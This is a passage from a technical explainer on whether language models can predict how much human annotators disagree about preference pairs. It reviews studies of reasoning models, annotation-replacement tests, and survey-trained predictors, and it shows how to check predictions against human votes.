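A developer can also ask one model how people would split, instead of counting models' votes. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, using models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. Asking for the split usually beat counting ten answers from the same model, but the estimates were still poor for preference data. On HelpSteer2, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement averaged 0.18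 in the best setting, compared with about 0.4 for hate speech. With so few annotator votes per pair, even a perfect predictor would have a correlation below 1.

Reasoning did not reliably help. Ordinary chat models improved when they reasoned step by step before answering. But on the items that divided annotators most, models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers beat their ordinary counterparts in only 9 of 50 matched comparisons. In a sample of cases that Ni and colleagues read, the reasoning models mostly worked as if everyone would apply the guidelines the same way.

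Two small networks trained on human votes did no better on HelpSteer2, with correlations of 0.003 and 0.020. But they had the smallest errors on nearly even votes, at about 10 percentage points. A network that predicted roughly 50% for every pair would produce both results, since a 3 to 2 vote is 10 points from even. A model can therefore have a low error on contested pairs without being able to distinguish them from other pairs.

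The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models, including more recent ones, on 20 datasets. The test replaces one of three human annotations of each item with a model's, and the model passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%. With the best prompting method for each model, 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed.

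A model that passes the test can still hide disagreement. On MultiPref, agreement among three human annotators was 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance. Replacing one of them with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33. Higher agreement helps anyone who wants one reliable label, but it makes people look less divided than they are. For studies of disagreement, Omar and colleagues recommend a stricter version of the test, which a model fails if it raises agreement too much.

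They also tested whether models could stand in for particular groups. On a smaller DICES dataset, four models passed when the annotators came from the whole pool. Only one passed in all 13 demographic groups, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators.

In *TaP* (2025), language models that labelled 300 preference pairs also agreed with each other over 90% of the time, well above the rate among human annotators. A panel of such models would make many questions that divide people look settled.

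*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), however, reports that models disagree with each other much more on texts that divide human coders. Similarly, in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models chose "hard to say" more often on questions that split three human annotators. These results are compatible with Kohli's correlation of 0.30, since even a weak relationship can produce a clear difference between group averages. Model votes may therefore help a developer decide which pairs to send to more people, but they can't replace those people's votes.

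### Predicting disagreement on new topics

A developer could collect enough votes on some questions, train a model to predict disagreement, and apply it to the rest. This works only if what the model learns carries over to topics outside its training data. No published study appears to have tested this for reward models. Fang and colleagues, for example, held out part of each dataset for validation, so the validation pairs resembled the training pairs. *Diverging Preferences* applied its rating classifier to prompts from another source, WildBench, but had no human votes to check the predictions against.

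Evidence on accuracy gives some reason for doubt. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained reward models on labels from weaker models and tested them on other preference datasets. Large gains on the original dataset often did not carry over to the others. One training method did very well on a safety dataset but had a negative transfer score on the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF.

The best test of predicted disagreement on new topics uses opinion polls. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained language models on 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center to predict how 22 social groups would answer. They tested the models on about 500 other Pew questions, including some on topics absent from training, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, run by a different organisation. The error in the table measures how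 far the predicted shares of respondents would have to move along the ordered answers to match the real shares.

| Prediction | Error on Pew questions | Error on the General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best model without training | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Trained models | 0.094–0.106 | 0.096–0.121 |
| Another sample of real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

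The trained models closed roughly half to two thirds of the gap between guessing equal shares for every answer and using a fresh sample of people. Some knowledge of where people differ evidently carries over to new questions. But the models had an easier task than a reward model, because a poll question states the issue and lists the answers. A reward model has to predict which of the many differences between two long responses people would care about.

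New questions also seem harder for models than new populations. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) found slightly worse predictions for unseen questions than for unseen countries. Knowing who the annotators are can help with new material. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a model that learned to rate the sentiment of tweets was more accurate on blog posts when it also received each annotator's age, region and other traits. That experiment tested predictions of individual labels, not of how much annotators would disagree.

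Models that predict rater disagreement can have an acceptable average error and still fail on the contested questions that matter most. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found a moderate correlation between predicted and actual variance in people's ratings, but its models often underestimated disagreement on items where raters took opposing sides.

### Why a low predicted spread is not agreement

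Training fits a model's predicted spread to votes on the training questions. The loss doesn't determine what the model should predict for a question unlike any of them, so the model relies on whatever features that question shares with familiar ones. A model trained mostly on questions about recipes and code may learn that people rarely disagree about two polite, accurate and well-organised answers. It could then predict little disagreement among people judging two such answers about assisted dying.

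The predicted spread represents variation in people's judgments, not a shortage of data, so it also can't show whether the model has had any relevant training. Comparing the spreads predicted by several models may reveal some of the uncertainty caused by a lack of data, but models trained on the same votes can all make the same mistake.

Even on familiar questions, a low prediction is weak evidence that a question is uncontested. Suppose 20% of new questions are contested, and the best detector in *Diverging Preferences* still catches about 23% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. Then about 18% of the unflagged questions are contested, which is only slightly below the original 20%. The difference is even smaller if the detector does worse on new topics.

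Human votes on the new questions can test the model's predictions if the sample includes questions the model rated as uncontroversial. Checking only the flagged questions would reveal false alarms but not disputes the model missed. If a developer collected 20 votes on each of 100 randomly chosen unflagged questions and found none contested, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the unflagged questions would show a contested vote among similar voters.
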